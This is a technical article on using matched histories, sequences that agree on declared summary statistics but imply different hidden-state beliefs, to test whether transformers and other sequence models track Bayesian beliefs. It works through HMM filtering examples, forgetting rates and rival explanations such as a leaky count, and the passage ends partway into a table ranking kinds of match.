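# Matched Histories as a Test of Whether a Learned Model Tracks Hidden State

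## Hidden states, beliefs and the two hypotheses

A sequence model, such as a language model, is a program that takes a series of observations, such as the words of a text or the moves of a game, and assigns probabilities to what comes next. In many settings the observations depend on a hidden state that is never observed directly, such as the cards in an opponent's hand or the position of a robot whose camera shows the same grey corridor on every floor. A model can predict such data in at least two ways. It may keep a probability for each possible hidden state and revise those probabilities with every new observation, or it may keep only a simple summary of the observations, such as how often each one has occurred and what the last few were.

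On ordinary data the two methods give nearly the same answers, so good predictions are not enough to tell which one a model uses. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, illustrate this with tic-tac-toe. A program could predict every next board perfectly from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say it has a model of the game. In their view, arguments over "world models" are often about whether good results will carry over to data unlike the test set, which depends on how the system works inside.

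Matched histories can be used to tell the two methods apart. An experimenter picks two series of observations that agree on every summary in a declared set but imply different probabilities for the unseen part, then checks whether the model's outputs or internal activity differ between them. To say exactly what this test shows, we need some terms, mostly from probability theory and the study of planning under uncertainty.

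### Histories and hidden states

A history is everything a model has observed so far, in order, including its own actions. Talvitie and Singh (2014), in *Learning to Make Predictions In Partially Observable Environments Without a Generative Model*, write it as an alternating string of actions and observations. They call a system Markov when the latest observation is enough to predict its future, and partially observable when it is not. Their example is the street game Three Card Monte. The dealer shows where the ace is, turns the cards face down and then swaps two of them at every step. A player who sees cards 1 and 2 change places cannot work out where the ace is without remembering where it was before. The ace's location is a hidden state, which is a part of the situation that generates the observations but is not one of them.

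A player who catches every swap always knows where the ace is, but most hidden states leave more doubt. The standard mathematical description of them is the hidden Markov model (HMM), which has a fixed number of hidden states. At each step it moves to a next state, possibly the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state, and emits a symbol with probabilities that depend only on its state. An observer sees only the symbols. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) specifies an HMM by its initial state probabilities, a matrix of transition probabilities and a matrix of emission probabilities.

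The running example is an HMM with two hidden states, L and R, and two symbols, a and b. At each step the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then emits a with probability 0.8 if it is now in L and 0.2 if it is now in R, and otherwise emits b. The process stays in one state for ten steps on average, so a long stretch of mostly a's suggests L, but any single a is weak evidence for it.

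When the observer can also act, the corresponding description is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds actions that affect how the state changes and a reward that the agent tries to maximise. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, illustrate it with a corridor of four squares. The third square is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. A move blocked by the end of the corridor leaves the agent where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain squares. If it moves east and does not find the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164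 and 0.736. The agent has made the same observation after both moves, but the probabilities have shifted a good deal because its actions are also part of the history.

### Updating a belief

Those lists of probabilities are called beliefs. A belief is the posterior probability distribution over the hidden state given the history, and the term does not imply a mind. Kaelbling and colleagues explain why the most probable state alone is not enough. A lost agent may do best to look for a landmark, and only the full distribution shows how uncertain the agent is about its location. Once the belief is known, no further detail of the history would improve the estimate of the current state.

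For an HMM, the update takes one line. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, define a matrix T(x) for each symbol x. Its entry in row i and column j is the joint probability of emitting x and moving to state j, given that the process was in state i. With the belief as a row of probabilities, the rule is

new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T(x)).

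The product gives, for each state, the probability that the process is now in that state and has just emitted x. Dividing these probabilities by their sum turns them back into a distribution. The sum is also the probability of x under the old belief, so the same calculation gives both the prediction and the update.

In the running example, staying in L and emitting a has probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and moving from L to R and emitting a has probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The row for R works the same way, with 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So T(a) has the rows (0.72, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.18). Start from an even prior, (0.5, 0.5), and let the first symbol be a. The product has the entries

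- for L: 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.40
- for R: 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.10

and dividing by their sum, 0.50, gives P(L) = 0.80. A second a gives 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.592 for L and 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.052 for R, hence P(L) = 0.592/0.644, or 0.92. For b, the rows of T(b) are (0.18, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.72), and the steps are the same.

| History | P(L) | Probability that the next symbol is a |
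|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| a | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| a a | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| a a b | 0.56 | 0.53 |

If the state could never switch, two a's would have raised P(L) to 0.94. The chance of a switch makes P(L) lower after two a's and also limits how high it can rise. Starting from the even prior, P(L) levels off a little above 0.96, however long the run of a's.

These numbers are for a process that moves first and then emits from the new state, as in the HMM task of *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025). If the old state emitted before the process moved, the belief about the current state after one *a* would be 0.74 instead of 0.80.

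### Transformers, activations and probes

Most of these models are transformers. A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of tokens (words, word pieces or other symbols) through a stack of layers, in which a mechanism called attention combines information from different positions (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). In the versions relevant here, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The network is usually trained on next-token prediction. At every position it outputs a probability for each possible next token, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable.

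At each position the network maintains a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Jurafsky and Martin take this description from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The numbers in such vectors are the model's activations. To find out what the activations encode, researchers train a probe, a simple and usually linear predictor that tries to predict a quantity such as P(L) from them. A high score is weaker evidence than it looks if simple features of the input already predict the quantity (Garg, 2026, *How High Is 0.6?*).

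### The two hypotheses

In this section, h is a history, b(h) is the belief it implies, and z(h) is the model's internal state, meaning its activations after processing h. A summary statistic is any quantity computed from the history that discards some of it, and s(h) stands for the values of a declared set of these statistics.

*Belief tracking* is the hypothesis that some part of the activations z(h) varies with the belief b(h) across histories, and that the model's later computation depends on that part in the way a prediction depends on a belief.

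The *statistic-only hypothesis* (or public-statistic compression) is that z(h) is a function of s(h) alone. Two histories with equal statistics then produce equal internal states, even if they imply different things about the hidden state. An experiment can refute this hypothesis only if the set of statistics is specified, for example as "counts of each symbol plus the last three symbols" rather than "surface statistics of some kind". A sensible set for a transformer also includes trivial statistics such as position in the sequence, because the activations depend on them anyway.

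Under both hypotheses, the model has access only to the observed history, and the hypotheses differ in which function of that history it computes. A belief about the hidden state is itself such a function, because the update rule takes in only past symbols and fixed numbers. Dai and colleagues note that a model's activations and the quantities they probe for are both deterministic functions of the same observed sequence.

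Sometimes the two functions are the same. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives the example of a hidden source that never changes and emits the symbol A with probability either 0.8 or 0.2. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.8 source by four, and each other symbol divides them by four, so the difference between the two counts determines the posterior. A model that keeps this one number is both tracking the belief and compressing a public statistic, and no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions. The two functions differ in the L and R example because the hidden state can switch. Old symbols then count for less than recent ones, so histories with equal counts can imply different beliefs.

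Both hypotheses can also be false. A model might run the update rule with the wrong switching probability. Its internal state would then depend on more than any short list of statistics but still not match the correct belief. Even successful tracking is approximate. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained small transformers on a three-state HMM and found that the belief became easier to read from the activations as prediction improved. But in a run ten times longer than the others, the read-out error stopped falling, rose somewhat and began to level off with the read-out still short of the exact Bayesian belief.

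A transformer can also track beliefs without working through the history one symbol at a time, because it can look back at all earlier tokens and compute the posterior at once. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) tests which method a fine-tuned language model uses by blocking some of the attention between positions. A mask that allowed only the all-at-once calculation lowered the model's agreement with Bayes' rule by 16%, while one that allowed only the step-by-step calculation lowered it by 28%. The smaller loss suggests that the model computes the posterior all at once. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that read text about objects moving between boxes. Their activations at the final token did not encode the contents of all the boxes; the models gathered the relevant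 information about a box once the question named it. A probe that finds no belief at one position may therefore have been applied too early, or to a variable that the task had not yet made relevant.

### Why ordinary data hardly separate them

Theory gives good reason to expect beliefs inside a next-token predictor. Two beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for the tokens after that. Shai and colleagues argue that a predictor that merged two such beliefs would predict those later tokens less well, and they found that a linear map recovers beliefs from the residual streams of small transformers. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a geometric version of the argument, in which contexts whose predictive vectors (a generalisation of beliefs) lie close together must lead to similar predictions about the future. The argument is strongest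 for recurrent networks, which have to carry everything forward in a single state. Shai and colleagues concede that its implications are much less obvious for transformers, which can consult earlier tokens again.

It also gives little indication of how much worse a predictor does when it doesn't track the belief exactly, and the difference can be tiny. In the running example, a predictor that ignores the history has an average loss of 1 bit per symbol. The best predictor that uses only the last symbol has a loss of 0.939 bits. Using the last two symbols lowers this to 0.921, and using the last three lowers it to 0.914. No predictor can get below 0.906, however much it remembers. Tracking the belief exactly therefore lowers the loss by less than a hundredth of a bit compared with remembering three symbols, so training only weakly favors it.

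*Prediction with a Short Memory* (Sharan, Kakade and colleagues, 2016) proved a general result of this kind. For any HMM with n hidden states, the best predictor that uses only the most recent (log n)/ε observations comes within ε, on average, of an optimal predictor that knows the HMM and has the entire past. This holds even if the process has very long-range dependencies. A predictor with a short window can do badly only when the next symbol carries information about the more distant past. Once that symbol arrives, the window contains it and the information it carries. An HMM with n states can supply at most log n bits of this information, which limits how often the predictor can do badly. For two states, the theorem guarantees only that a window of three symbols comes within a third of a bit on average, so the running example is far more favourable than the worst case.

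Trained models show the same near-agreement. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary prose while a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, influenced its choice of words. A small transformer trained on that text encoded the belief about the variable well enough for a linear probe to explain 49% of the belief's variance. A control model was trained on text in which the variable jumped randomly among the same eight values instead of following the ring. On the same documents, a probe of the control explained 41%. The hidden variable kept the same value for about twenty tokens at a time, so recent tokens were usually enough to identify it without any knowledge of how it moved. The control may well track a belief under the wrong transition rule, so it is not a clean example of the statistic-only hypothesis, but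 the small gap shows how much of a probe's score can come from evidence that both models share.

Dai and colleagues found some support for the short-window hypothesis. They trained a one-layer transformer on a three-state HMM, and it learned to implement, almost exactly, a linear predictor over the last eight symbols. They had reduced the network to the smallest size that solved the task, so the result is better evidence of what is sufficient for the task than of what larger models do.

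Sharan and colleagues see the theorem partly as a criticism of average error as a measure, because a model that captures no long-range structure can still score well on it. They suggest scoring a predictor only at a chosen set of time steps, so that easy successes at other steps cannot offset its failures.

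## When equal statistics leave beliefs different

Two histories that agree on every statistic imply the same belief, because the full sequence is itself a statistic and the histories must therefore be identical. An experimenter therefore matches histories on a declared set of summary statistics and lets the rest vary. A matched pair is two histories that agree on the declared set but imply different beliefs.

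Whether two histories with equal statistics can lead to different beliefs about the hidden state depends on the process and the declared set of statistics, not on the model under test. Some combinations of process and set have no such pair, and it is better to know this before searching for one.

### Sufficient statistics

A declared set is sufficient if any two possible histories with equal statistics also lead to equal beliefs, that is, if s(h) = s(h′) implies b(h) = b(h′). A matched pair is a counterexample, so matched pairs exist if and only if the declared set is not sufficient.

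The full history and the belief are both sufficient statistics, but most short lists of statistics are not sufficient. *What Is a Macrostate?* notes that every method of prediction treats some histories as equivalent. For example, a model that uses only the last k symbols treats all histories ending in the same k symbols as equivalent. The two histories in a matched pair have the same declared statistics but lead to different beliefs. Each statistic added to the set rules out another rival explanation for a difference in the model, but it also removes candidate pairs, leaving none once the set is sufficient.

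### When the order of the symbols matters

Symbol counts are the simplest statistics. Two histories with equal counts differ only in the order of their symbols, so counts are sufficient exactly when order doesn't affect the belief. In *The Wasserstein Believer*, Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) write the belief as a composition of update functions, one for each step of the history. Order therefore matters unless these functions commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order.

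Suppose for now that the symbols can occur in any order, and call a belief reachable if some history leads to it. Then a matched pair with equal counts exists if and only if, for some reachable belief and some symbols x and y, updating the belief on x and then y gives a different result from updating it on y and then x.

One direction is immediate. If, starting from the belief after history h, updating on x then y gives a different belief from updating on y then x, then h followed by xy and h followed by yx are a matched pair.

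For the other direction, suppose that from every reachable belief, observing x then y leads to the same belief as observing y then x, for all x and y. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring symbols can turn any history into any other with the same counts. Each swap leaves the earlier symbols unchanged, so the belief just before the swapped pair stays the same. By assumption, the belief just after the pair also stays the same, and because the later symbols are unchanged, so does the final belief. Any two histories with equal counts therefore imply the same belief, so there is no matched pair.

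In *Regularizing Towards Permutation Invariance in Recurrent Models*, Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and Globerson (2020) proved the second direction for recurrent neural networks, with the network's state in place of the belief. They wanted networks to ignore order, so they added a training penalty on the squared difference between the states that the two orders of a pair of inputs produce. Checking pairs is enough, so they avoid the exponential computation needed to check every reordering of a sequence.

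In the running example, with hidden states L and R, the two-symbol histories *ab* and *ba* are a matched pair for counts. From the even prior, *ab* gives P(L) = 0.416 and *ba* gives 0.584, and *ab* also leaves P(L) lower than *ba* does from every other starting belief. Three Card Monte is an example without uncertainty. If the ace starts in position 2 and the dealer swaps cards 1 and 2 and then cards 2 and 3, as in Talvitie and Singh's sample game, the ace ends in position 1. If the dealer reverses the order of the swaps, the ace ends in position 3.

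The proof needs the assumption that every order can occur. Suppose a source prints either *aabb* or *bbaa*, depending on a hidden coin toss. The two strings have equal counts and reveal opposite results of the toss, so they are a matched pair. But any series of neighbouring swaps from one to the other passes through strings that the source never prints, and *ab* and *ba* are never both possible next, so the check on pairs of symbols finds nothing.

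A stricter check also records a difference whenever one order can occur and the other cannot. If it finds no differences, counts are sufficient, because every swap then leads from one possible history to another with the same belief. If the only differences it finds are impossible orders, counts may or may not be sufficient. For example, a source that always prints *abababab* can start with *ab* but not *ba*, but it has only one history of each length, so it has no matched pairs. In HMMs where every hidden state can emit every symbol, including the running example, every order is possible, so this case doesn't arise.

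### A worked pair

The histories *ab* and *ba* end in different symbols, so a model that remembered only the last symbol could tell them apart. The pair *aaaabbba* and *abbbaaaa* is harder to separate. Starting from the even prior, the update rule gives these beliefs:

| Step | First history | P(L) | Second history | P(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.800 | a | 0.800 |
| 2 | a | 0.919 | b | 0.416 |
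| 3 | a | 0.953 | b | 0.160 |
| 4 | a | 0.962 | b | 0.069 |
| 5 | b | 0.625 | a | 0.423 |
| 6 | b | 0.272 | a | 0.758 |
| 7 | b | 0.104 | a | 0.906 |
| 8 | a | 0.473 | a | 0.950 |

Both histories have eight symbols, five *a*'s and three *b*'s, and both begin and end with *a*. Their two-symbol counts also agree, with *aa* three times, *bb* twice, and *ab* and *ba* once each. Yet the hidden state is almost completely uncertain after the first history, while L is very likely after the second. An exact predictor would assign *a* a probability of 0.487 as the next symbol after the first history and 0.716 after the second. The three-symbol counts differ, since *aab* occurs only in the first history and *baa* only in the second.

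The two histories are also equally probable, at about 0.00375 each, because one is the other reversed and the process is time-reversible. The two hidden states are equally likely at the start, and switching is equally likely in both directions, so a path of hidden states has the same probability forwards and backwards. Each symbol depends only on the state that emitted it, so a sequence of symbols also has the same probability in both directions. A difference in a model's activations therefore cannot come from one history being rarer overall. It could still come from how surprising the latest symbol was, since the final *a* had a probability of 0.31 in the first history and 0.69 in the second.

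### Processes in which counts are enough

The gap between the two beliefs depends on how often the hidden state switches. Keeping the emission probabilities and changing only the switching probability gives:

| Switching probability | P(L) after *aaaabbba* | P(L) after *abbbaaaa* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 0.01 | 0.755 | 0.948 |
| 0.1 | 0.473 | 0.950 |
| 0.3 | 0.683 | 0.881 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

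If the state never switches, only the difference between the two counts matters, as with Chedid's unchanging source. Both histories have two more *a*'s than *b*'s, which gives odds of 4 × 4, or 16, to 1. If the state switches half the time, each step is a fresh coin toss, and only the last symbol carries information about the current state. Order matters between these extremes because the state lasts long enough for earlier symbols to be informative, but not long enough for them to count as much as recent ones.

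The Tiger problem, a standard example of a POMDP, belongs in the first row of that table if the agent only listens. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent facing two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, and the agent hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.85. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. From even odds, the best policy is to listen until one side is two sounds ahead, which gives a belief of 0.97. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, it should wait for a lead of five. Here too the difference between the counts determines the belief, so no matched pair of listening histories exists for counts.

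Opening a door changes this because the problem then restarts with the tiger placed at random, and the belief returns to 0.5. An agent that hears the tiger on the left twice and then opens a door has a belief of 0.5 about the new tiger, while one that opens a door first and then hears the tiger on the left twice has a belief of 0.97. The two histories can contain the same actions and observations in a different order, so an experimenter who wants matched pairs in this task has to include a reset.

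The order-free case is special. A process is exchangeable if reordering a sequence never changes its probability. *Countable Partially Exchangeable Mixtures* (Prosdocimi and Finesso, 2013) restates a theorem of Dharmadhikari about HMMs whose hidden chain has no transient states (states it eventually leaves for good). If the output of such an HMM is exchangeable, it has the same distribution as a mixture in which one random draw at the start picks a source, which then emits every symbol independently. Such a mixture is itself an HMM whose hidden state never changes.

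Counts can also be sufficient when the output is not exchangeable. Suppose a hidden state starts at a known value, flips whenever the process emits *a* and stays the same whenever it emits *b*. The state keeps changing, but it depends only on whether the number of *a*'s so far is odd or even. An experimenter should therefore check the updates to see whether order matters, instead of assuming it does because the hidden state changes.

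For two-symbol counts, the corresponding processes are mixtures of Markov chains, in which the hidden draw picks a table of transition probabilities between visible symbols. Any such mixture gives equal probability to two strings with the same first symbol and two-symbol counts. *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014) states that if a process keeps returning to its starting symbol, this property is enough to make it a mixture of Markov chains. Prosdocimi and Finesso extend Dharmadhikari's theorem to the same setting. The running example lacks this property. The histories *aaaabbba* and *abbbaaaa* are equally probable, but adding one more *a* to each gives probabilities of 0.0018 and 0.0027, even though the longer strings still have the same first symbol and two-symbol counts.

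### Matching recent symbols as well

A model that keeps counts and remembers the last few symbols could tell the two histories in the worked example apart, because their second-to-last symbols differ. Appending the same symbols to both histories removes this difference from the recent symbols and keeps the counts equal, but it also brings the beliefs closer. The gaps below are calculated from unrounded beliefs.

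| Appended symbols | Shared ending | P(L), first history | P(L), second history | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | a | 0.473 | 0.950 | 0.476 |
| a | a a | 0.786 | 0.961 | 0.175 |
| a a | a a a | 0.915 | 0.964 | 0.049 |
| b a | a b a | 0.571 | 0.849 | 0.278 |

The gap between the two beliefs shrinks by nine-tenths when both histories end in *aaa*, but by less than half when both end in *aba*. A run of *a*'s pushes both beliefs toward a limit near 0.96, which brings them together, while the mixed evidence in *aba* keeps them away from that limit. How much the gap shrinks therefore depends on which recent symbols are matched as well as how many.

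This shrinkage is a general property of HMMs. When two filters, the procedures that update beliefs, start from different beliefs and receive the same observations, their beliefs usually converge. This applies to two histories with a common ending, where the starting points are the beliefs just before that ending. Ye, Ma and Qian (2017), in *Estimate exponential memory decay in Hidden Markov Model and its applications*, state that convergence is exponentially fast if the hidden chain can get from any state to any other without being locked into a fixed cycle, and if every state gives positive probability to every observation. In one of their three-state examples, they started filters from every possible belief, and after 40 shared observations all the beliefs lay within a small circle.

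They also describe two ways to find the rate. A contraction coefficient of the transition matrix bounds it for every sequence of observations. In the running example the coefficient is 0.8, so the difference between two beliefs, measured in log odds, shrinks by at least a fifth with each symbol. The typical rate comes from Lyapunov exponents, which measure the long-run growth of a product of random matrices. Here it follows from the determinant of T(a) and T(b), which is 0.128 for both, and the lowest possible loss, which is 0.906 bits per symbol. On average, each symbol multiplies the difference by 0.128 × 2^(2 × 0.906), or about 0.45, so six shared symbols typically reduce it to around a hundredth of its original size.

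In other processes, the difference between beliefs shrinks more slowly or not at all. Douc, Fort and colleagues, in *Forgetting of the initial distribution for Hidden Markov Models*, give conditions for a broader class of models in which the difference may shrink at only a polynomial rate. If the hidden state never switches, the conditions of Ye and colleagues fail, and a difference in log odds remains after any number of shared observations. The short-window theorem of Sharan and colleagues needs no such conditions because it bounds average prediction error, not the difference between beliefs.

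In the running example, the gap between the two beliefs shrinks as the same symbols are appended to both histories, but it never reaches zero because T(a) and T(b) have non-zero determinants. Counts combined with the last n symbols are therefore insufficient for every n, since appending the same n symbols to both histories in the worked pair always produces another matched pair. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) makes a related point about models that use only the last n observations. These models can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history, whereas a process with a few hidden states can have infinitely many.

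These later pairs are of little use if the gap between their beliefs is smaller than the model's precision. Feng and Meng (2026), in *Recursive memory for prediction and generation*, prove that for two-state HMMs like this one, the memory needed to answer any question about the future to within an error ε grows in proportion to log(1/ε). Rounding the belief at every step does little harm because the effect of each rounding error fades, as the effect of the starting belief does. The two histories ending in *aaa* imply beliefs only 0.049 apart, so a network that tracked the belief with errors of up to 0.1 could treat them as equivalent. Finding no difference in how the network treats them would therefore not count against belief tracking.

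Feng and Meng also show that some statistics are poor descriptions of what a recurrent network could store. If a machine with a fixed-size state reaches the same state after two histories of equal length, it will treat them identically after every common continuation. The number of ones among the last n bits takes only about log₂ n bits to store, but a machine that stored only this count could not update it, because the count does not determine whether the bit leaving the window is a zero or a one. For a recurrent network, the statistic-only hypothesis therefore needs a set of statistics that the network can update from their old values and the next symbol. A transformer does not have this restriction, because it can look back at the earlier tokens and count again.

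### Grouping histories by their futures

A belief refers to hidden states that someone chose when writing down the process. Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, groups histories without using hidden states. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) put two histories in the same causal state if each possible future has the same probability after either history. One can build these groups in stages, separating histories that differ in their predictions for the next symbol, then for the next two, and so on. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that causal states are the smallest summary that predicts as well as the full history, and that this summary is essentially unique. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026) applies the same rule to one-dimensional chains of magnetic spins.

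Singh and colleagues connect the two descriptions with a table that has a row for each history and a column for each test (a possible future sequence). Each entry is the probability of that future after that history. For an HMM, a history's row is its belief multiplied by a fixed matrix that lists the probability of every future from each hidden state. Histories with equal beliefs therefore have equal rows. A predictive state representation replaces the belief with the probabilities of a few core tests, from which the rest of the row can be computed. In the running example one probability is enough, because the chance that the next symbol is *a* equals 0.26 + 0.48 × P(L).

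Histories with the same predicted future can still imply different beliefs about the hidden state. Suppose two hidden states have identical futures, but the process enters one after an *a* and the other after a *b*. Histories ending in *a* and *b* then imply different beliefs, but no later observation depends on the difference. Training on prediction doesn't reward a model for representing this difference, and a model that ignores it can predict just as well. A matched pair is therefore a fair test of a predictor only if the two histories differ in their futures as well as their beliefs, which means they must belong to different causal states.

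In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) include this requirement in their definition of a belief state, which is any function of the history that is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. They note that a transformer can predict the next token perfectly without its final-layer vector at each position being a belief state, because attention can retrieve earlier tokens when they become relevant. They prove that the vector must be a belief state if, in addition to perfect next-token prediction, the current vector and the next token are enough to predict the next vector.

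## What each kind of match rules out

Suppose that a model's activations differ between the two histories of a matched pair. The case against the statistic-only hypothesis then has three premises:

1. If the hypothesis is true, the internal state is a function of the declared statistics: z(h) = g(s(h)) for some function g.
2. The two histories have equal statistics: s(h) = s(h′).
3. The internal states differ: z(h) ≠ z(h′).

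A function cannot give two outputs for the same input, so the internal state is not a function g of the statistics s alone, however complicated g is. Comparing a probe with a predictor trained on the statistics is less conclusive, because a poor predictor makes the statistics look less informative than they are.

However, this conclusion only rules something out. To conclude that the model tracks beliefs, we also need the premise that the difference between its internal states follows the difference between the beliefs.

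The easiest premise to check is that the statistics are equal, because the experimenter calculates them from the histories without running the model. But the argument excludes only functions of the declared statistics. For example, symbol counts cannot explain a difference between *ab* and *ba*, which have the same counts, but a memory of the last symbol could.

### Why a difference is not enough

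Almost any two histories produce different internal states in almost any transformer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. If the network consists of smooth operations, the squared distance between the two activation vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because some weights make the last position attend almost entirely to the first token at which the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore give the two prompts different activations with probability one, and training by gradient descent preserves this property. Nikolaou and colleagues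 also found no two prompts with the same activations in billions of comparisons on six language models.

The theorem has exceptions, such as networks with coarsely rounded numbers or two tokens with identical encodings, but it covers even untrained networks, which have learned nothing about any hidden state. The statistic-only hypothesis, taken literally, is therefore known to be false of most transformers without any experiment. The version worth testing is that the part of the internal state that the model's predictions depend on is a function of s to within a stated error. To refute this version, an experimenter has to show that the model's outputs, or a probe's readings of its activations, differ between matched histories by more than that error.

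### Differences that follow the belief

Let r be a fixed, simple map from activations to beliefs, such as a linear probe. The further premise is that

r(z(h)) − r(z(h′)) ≈ b(h) − b(h′)

for matched pairs that played no part in choosing r. One pair cannot establish this, because an experimenter could label any difference between two vectors a change in belief. With two hidden states, even a randomly chosen direction gets the sign right half the time. The test needs many pairs whose beliefs differ by different amounts, and the difference in the readings should shrink and change sign along with the difference in the beliefs.

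Untrained networks can also pass part of this test. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to predict future reward in two tasks from mouse experiments. An odour signalled that a drink would follow after a variable delay. In one task the drink never came on 10% of trials, so after a long wait it was uncertain whether the drink was late or the trial was already over. A linear map from the networks' activity explained 61% and 67% of the variance of the beliefs in the two tasks after training, compared with 38% and 41% before. The untrained networks responded briefly to each odour and reward, and the beliefs depend heavily on how recent those events are. A trained model should therefore follow the belief more closely than the same network with random weights.

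Li and colleagues also require that, for a world model to count as "learned", no function from the same simple class as the probe can compute the same quantity from the raw input. In the running example, a weighted sum of the past symbols belongs to that class and comes close to the belief.

### The leaky count

A critic can always propose a finer statistic than the ones an experimenter declares. For the running example, a good candidate is a leaky count, which starts at zero. Each step multiplies the total by 0.8, then adds log 4 if the symbol is *a* or subtracts log 4 if it is *b*. Treating the total as the log odds of L gives a probability to compare with the exact belief.

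| History | Exact P(L) | P(L) from the leaky count |
|---|---|---|
| *aaaabbba* | 0.473 | 0.588 |
| *abbbaaaa* | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| *aaaab* | 0.625 | 0.868 |
| *baaaabb* | 0.267 | 0.440 |
| *aababab* | 0.387 | 0.449 |

The first two rows are the running pair. The leaky count also differs between these histories, in the right direction and by a similar amount, so a model that separates them could be using either quantity.

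The resemblance is not an accident. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, wrote the exact Bayesian update for two hidden states in log odds. If the state switches with probability H, the old log odds L become

L + log((1 − H)/H + e^(−L)) − log((1 − H)/H + e^L)

before the evidence from the new observation is added. (Here L is a number, not the hidden state.) Near even odds, this expression is approximately (1 − 2H) × L. A switching probability of 0.1 therefore gives a decay of 0.8, and log 4 is the evidence from one symbol, because *a* is four times as likely in one state as in the other. At high certainty the approximation fails. However strong the old belief was, the possibility of a switch limits the odds carried forward to (1 − H)/H, or 9 to 1. The leaky count has no such limit. After a long run of *a*'s it approaches a probability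 of 0.999, while the exact belief levels off at 0.964. One *b* then lowers the exact belief much further, as the row for *aaaab* shows.

The leaky count can reasonably be called an approximate belief. Its decay and step size come from the switching and emission probabilities, which a plain record of frequencies would not need. *Foraging models explain human exploration in uncertain tasks* uses a similar exponential filter to track a changing rate because it needs less computation than Bayesian tracking, and *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* derives exponential forgetting from a penalty on precise beliefs. But the leaky count is a weighted sum in which each symbol's contribution depends only on how long ago it occurred, whereas under Bayes' rule it also depends on how certain the observer already was.

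The label should depend on the claim being tested. Finding that a model keeps a leaky count would support the claim that it carries roughly the right information about the hidden state. But a leaky count is a rival explanation to the claim that the model computes the Bayesian posterior, so testing that claim requires histories on which the two diverge. Glaze and colleagues ran such a test with people, who judged which of two triangles on a screen was the source of a series of star positions while the source occasionally switched. The exact Bayesian update described the participants' choices better than an accumulator with an adjustable leak.

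A trained transformer can contain both quantities. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studied one-layer transformers trained on a family of three-state HMMs. The attention step added up a separate contribution from each past token, with weights that decayed exponentially with distance and hardly depended on the token's identity. In one model, the weight fell to roughly 0.55 of its value with each step back. The next part of the layer, which works on each position separately, then transformed these sums into a close match to the exact beliefs. An experimenter who measured only after the attention step would have found something like a leaky count, even though the belief could be found at the end of the layer.

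A new search for matched pairs is not enough to rule out a leaky count, because with a decay of 0.8 no two different histories have exactly the same total. With totals measured in units of log 4, any two histories can be compared from the last symbol backwards until they first differ. Dividing the difference between their totals by the weight of that position gives a leading term of ±2, or ±1 if the shorter history has run out, plus terms that each contain a positive power of 4/5. Multiplying by a large enough power of 5 turns every term into a whole number. Every term except the leading one is then divisible by 4, so the sum cannot be zero and the totals must differ.

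With unlimited precision, the leaky count therefore determines the whole history and is a sufficient statistic. The practical alternative to an exact match is a near match. The histories *baaaabb* and *aababab* have the same counts and the same last symbol, and their leaky counts give probabilities only 0.009 apart, while the exact beliefs differ by 0.121. If a model's readings differ by about 0.12, a leaky count can explain this only if the model magnifies small differences in the count more than tenfold. Ruling out the leaky count therefore requires assuming that g is not that steep, which exact matches do not require.

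### Ranking the matches

Matches differ in how close the excluded explanation comes to belief tracking.

| What the two histories share | What a relevant difference in the model excludes | An explanation that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol counts | The model keeps only frequencies | It remembers the last symbol |
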